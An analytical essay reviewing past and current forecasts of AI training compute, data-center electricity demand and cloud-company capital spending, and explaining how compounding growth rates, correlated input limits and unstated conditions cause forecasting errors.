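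The prediction that training compute would fall behind the trend was correct. The trend implied a training run of about 9e25 FLOP by the end of 2021, but developers reached that size only about three years later. For July 2025 it implied about 5e29 FLOP, a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The prediction was fairly safe, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied for its release date.

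Lohn and Musser's conclusion held even though their price forecast was too high. At their price of $450 for a day of computing at 1e15 operations per second, training Grok 4 would have cost $2.6 billion, about five times as much as at 2024 rental prices. But when compute grows 11.5-fold a year, a fivefold error in the price changes the date when training reaches a given cost by only eight months.

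Lohn and Musser were less successful at predicting what would follow. They expected developers to rely less on increasing compute, and advised governments to focus on attracting researchers. Instead, compute kept growing very fast, though at a slower rate that companies could afford. According to CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), the compute of leading systems rose 350 million-fold in 13 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4 it rose more than 1,500-fold. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing, but spending since then makes that hard to believe. Forecasters can show that one growth rate is impossible without knowing which slower rate investors will pay for.

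### Half of America's electricity

An older forecast erred in the opposite direction, greatly overestimating demand. In 1999 the writers Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued that the internet would require much more coal-fired power. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, attributes the claim to the American coal industry and describes it as a prediction that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020.

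In 2023 data centers used 4.4 percent. That figure leaves out personal computers, phones and most network equipment, but tripling it to allow for them would still give only 13 percent. The error most likely came from giving too little weight to improvements in efficiency. If computers became 28 percent more efficient each year, as AI chips recently have, a forecaster who assumed no efficiency gains from 1999 to 2020 would overstate the electricity needed for a given amount of computing by a factor of nearly 180.

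Lovins writes that power companies built hundreds of unneeded plants after such claims, and that investors lost money. He thinks the same could happen with AI. He says data centers could plausibly account for about a quarter of the growth in American electricity use for the rest of this decade, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 62 percent for 2023 to 2030. The 1999 failure is a good reason to ask what a forecast assumes about efficiency, but it isn't evidence for the lower figure. Although AI chips have become more efficient every year, the power used by the largest sites has doubled every ten months.

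### Capital expenditure at the large cloud companies

In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* reported that capital expenditure at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown 70 percent a year since March 2023. If that rate continued, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026. The forecast did not account for limits on the companies' cash or on what suppliers could deliver.

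In June Epoch AI reported that spending was on track. It had projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion. One quarter is a weak test, because a forecast that repeated the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have missed by only 10 percent. The later figures are better evidence. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the 2026 total at $777 billion. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) gives $330 billion for the first half and a forecast of $469 billion for the second, or $799 billion in all. The sources don't all count leases in the same way, but both totals are within 4 percent of the projection for the year.

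Wall Street analysts' forecasts were less accurate than Epoch AI's. In late 2025, according to Goldman Sachs Research's *Artificial Intelligence*, analysts expected the large cloud companies to spend $527 billion in 2026, which was about a third too low. Epoch AI had more information because it made its projection a few months later, but even then company statements and analysts' estimates implied slower growth than the trend.

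Epoch AI also projected that around the third quarter of 2026, the five companies' spending would overtake the cash from their operations, which was growing only 23 percent a year. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) confirms this, reporting that in their latest quarter the companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. It had expected Alphabet's spending to exceed its operating cash in early 2027 and Meta's to do so in the third quarter of that year, but by late 2026 only Microsoft still covered its spending.

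The companies kept spending by drawing on reserves or raising money, so a forecast that treated operating cash as a fixed limit would have wrongly predicted a halt. This was possible partly because large American companies began the boom with unusually large amounts of cash. S&P Global (2026) calculates that companies in the S&P 500 index held cash equal to 3.3 times their annual capital expenditure in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom, and have been drawing it down since.

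The closest thing to a supply limit in the 2026 figures is a small cut by Microsoft, which lowered its planned spending by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

Forecasts for later years are much further apart. According to Vanguard, analysts expect spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2030. Another four years of 70 percent growth would instead bring it to $6.4 trillion. There is reason to doubt both. To sustain 70 percent growth, the companies would have to raise several trillion dollars a year in outside funding unless their revenue grew far faster. The analysts' estimates, meanwhile, have consistently been too low. Mint reports that they have raised their estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183 percent, compared with a usual revision of 33 percent.

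Other forecasters have made similar corrections. According to Software Strategies Blog (2026), the research firm Dell'Oro put worldwide data center spending in 2030 at $1.7 trillion in February and at more than $3 trillion in August. Gartner raised its 2030 forecast for data center systems by 58 percent in one quarter. Forecasters who use their information well should revise downward about as often as upward. A long run of increases suggests that they keep expecting the boom to end too early, but it doesn't show when the boom will end.

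### What panels of forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

**Energy.** In late 2025 the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted the worldwide capacity of data centers of at least 100 megawatts at the end of 2030. The median forecast was 92 GW among experts, 86 GW among superforecasters and 83 GW among the public, compared with actual capacity of 36 GW in 2024. All three forecasts are within the IEA's range of 62 to 108 GW.

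Consultants give very different totals. The table compares two examples with the experts' median: McKinsey's forecast of total demand, in *Data center demands*, and Gergs and Saadi's (2026) forecast of active capacity, in *Forecasting Data Center Capacity Increases in the AI Era*.

| What the forecast counts | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites of at least 100 MW | 36 GW in 2024 | 92 GW in 2030 | 17% |
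| Total demand for capacity | 82 GW in 2025 | 219 GW in 2030 | 22% |
| Active capacity | 24.4 GW in 2025 | 147.1 GW in 2035 | 20% |

The forecasts' growth rates are nearly the same, but their starting figures for 2025 differ by a factor of more than three. Most of the gap between their final figures therefore comes from different definitions of capacity rather than different expectations about growth.

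The panel's median also looks low beside the spending forecasts. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $32 billion per gigawatt. If half of the five companies' capital expenditure bought capacity at that price, the spending that Vanguard lists for 2025 to 2028 would add 55 GW, bringing the total to 91 GW two years before the panel's date. This estimate ignores construction delays, rising prices and spending by everyone else. Still, the panel's median seems to require that the spending boom fades or a gigawatt becomes much more expensive.

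The panel expected private AI investment to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion by 2030, Aigazine reported, which is growth of about 12 percent a year. The cloud companies' capital expenditure grew much faster, at 70 percent, but this is a different quantity from private investment, so it doesn't prove the panel wrong.

**Capability.** In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task that any model would complete with 80 percent success on METR's tests by the end of the year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster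 expected this in 2028. At the recent doubling time of about four months, going from 3.1 to eight hours would take less than half a year.

The panel made a similar error on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 33 percent accuracy by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached that score by the time the institute published the forecast. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant solving five.

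These misses concern benchmarks, and the panel may do better on slower-moving questions. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as their labor.

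The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Growth under *GATE*'s planner is far higher, at 23 percent in 2027.

Medians also hide how widely forecasts vary. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a wide range would remain even if the experts settled all their disagreements. The wording of questions can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report because of an error in how it framed a question about the panel's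 own future judgments, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, gives the widest range. It says progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically by 2030. This range reflects the uncertainty honestly, but it can't be scored for accuracy because it includes nearly every outcome.

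### Where the errors come from

**Compounding growth rates.** If two forecasters use growth factors g₁ and g₂, their forecasts after T years differ by a factor of

(g₂/g₁)^T

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train notable AI models grows by a factor of 3.7 to 4.6 per year (90 percent interval). If those rates continue for five years, the high end of the range gives about 3 times as much computing power as the low end. For the ten largest language models, the interval is 3.1 to 7.3 per year, and the difference after five years is a factor of about 72.

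The effect of an error in the size of a limit depends on how fast demand grows. If demand grows by a factor g each year, a limit k times as high as estimated is reached ln k / ln g years later. In Lohn and Musser's forecast, a tenfold error in the number of chips would have moved the date by 11 months. For electricity demand growing 20 percent a year, an error of the same size would move the date by more than 12 years. Forecasts for inputs with slow-growing demand therefore require much more accurate estimates of the limit.

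Developers rarely publish how much computing power they have or use. Josh You wrote in his Epoch AI essay that he had no great estimate for any of the five leading developers, though OpenAI was easier to estimate than most because it had disclosed the total power of its data centers. If computing power grows fourfold a year, a threefold error in the starting value shifts every later date by only nine or ten months. A hidden change in the growth rate would distort forecasts more. If training compute had stopped growing after Grok 4, outsiders might not have noticed for a year or more.

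Requests for grid power can overstate future demand because a developer can apply in several places and build in only one, much as chip buyers placed duplicate orders during the pandemic. By February 2025, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests to connect 99 GW of new demand, up from 41 GW a year earlier and more than its record load. Data centers accounted for 41 GW of the new total. Texas counts such prospective demand in its forecasts, and ERCOT predicted that peak load would grow 73 percent by 2030. If each data center appeared in four applications, the 41 GW of data center requests would represent only about 10 GW of demand.

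Lovins proposes that regulators require developers to guarantee their future payments with bonds or insurance. Developers who weren't serious would probably withdraw, and the price of the insurance would reflect how likely insurers think the rest are to default.

Even if a developer builds a site, its electricity demand is hard to predict because it is the product of several uncertain quantities, such as the number of users, the computing each one needs and the electricity used per operation. If four such quantities could each be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors were independent, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If all the errors went in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 16.

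Companies read forecasts before deciding what to build, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a credible warning of a shortage persuades them to build more, the shortage may never come, and the warning will look wrong even though it helped prevent the shortage. The 1999 forecast instead encouraged companies to build plants for demand that never arrived.

Investors who expect cuts in AI spending may also make them more likely, by selling cloud companies' shares and so making it harder for those companies to raise money. PYMNTS reports that 52 percent of fund managers in a November 2026 survey expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to spend more. The cloud companies' customers are more confident, and none of 180 technology executives at large American firms, surveyed between May and July, planned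 to reduce their AI budgets.

### Several limits at once

Suppose a training run in 2030 needs enough chips, memory and electricity, and each has a 50 percent chance of being sufficient. If the three are independent, all of them suffice with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If they always suffice or fall short together, the probability is 50 percent, so the same three estimates can support a pessimistic forecast or a much more hopeful one.

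Investment makes the inputs move together. Suppose it is equally likely to be high or low, and each input suffices with probability p if it is high and 1 − p if it is low. Each input still has a 50 percent chance overall, but all three suffice with probability

½p³ + ½(1 − p)³

| Chance for each input if investment is high | If it is low | All three suffice | All three fall short | Mixed result |
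|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 26% | 26% | 48% |
| 90% | 10% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 27% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Epoch AI's 2024 simulation assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and in chip production. If every pair of three normally distributed inputs had that correlation, all three would suffice 25 percent of the time, close to the figure in the second row.

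There is good reason to expect a strong connection, because the same companies buy the chips and memory and sign the power contracts. By the end of 2025, five of them owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. S&P Global reports that analysts expect the same five to account for 52 percent of all capital expenditure in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 30 percent in 2025.

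This concentration also exposes all the inputs to the same shocks, which is why the chance that everything falls short rises in the table. According to S&P Global, an investment cycle turns when the next investment no longer returns more than it costs to finance. A rise in interest rates could therefore lead the same few companies to cancel chip orders, memory contracts and power projects within months. That rise could come from outside AI. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, warned that heavy demand for capital from infrastructure, remilitarization and government deficits could push rates up, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year* (2026).

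The supply of human text is less closely connected to the other inputs, because spending does little to increase it. If human text were one of the three inputs and unrelated to investment, and the other two were always either both sufficient or both insufficient, the probability that all three suffice would be 25 percent.

### Stating the conditions

In the second row of the table, the overall chance is 26 percent, but it is 51 percent if investment is high and less than 1 percent if investment is low. Giving only the average hides this difference, so a separate forecast for each level of spending is more useful. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* took a similar approach by also asking respondents what they would expect if AI progress were rapid.

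How much computing power a given amount of spending buys depends on the price and on how long suppliers have had to respond. CNAS (2024) projected that effective compute could reach about a million times the amount used for GPT-4, with funding from private companies as large as today's and no fundamental breakthrough in chips. Stating these conditions is helpful, but CNAS was uncertain about the date, and without one the projection can't be proved wrong. Lohn and Musser gave a growth rate, three possible price paths and a date for each, so it's possible to tell exactly what they got right. Cotra also published her assumed spending year by year, so later researchers could compare it with what companies spent.

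Epoch AI's estimate of a 2e29 FLOP training run in 2030 could take the same form. A three-month run would need the equivalent of 30 million H100s, which would cost about $200 billion, or $6,700 each. If the five large cloud companies spend $1.2 trillion that year, as analysts expect, the chips would take a sixth of their combined budgets. If spending instead follows the 70 percent trend, the chips would take 3 percent. If shortages doubled the price, the run would cost a third of the spending analysts expect, and probably no company would attempt it.

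The forecast would then be that, if the five companies spend at least $1.2 trillion a year and an H100-equivalent costs no more than $6,700, suppliers will be able to deliver enough chips and power by the end of 2030 for one developer to train a model with 2e29 FLOP. The forecast is wrong if both conditions are met and developers still can't get the chips or the power, but it goes untested if spending collapses in 2028.
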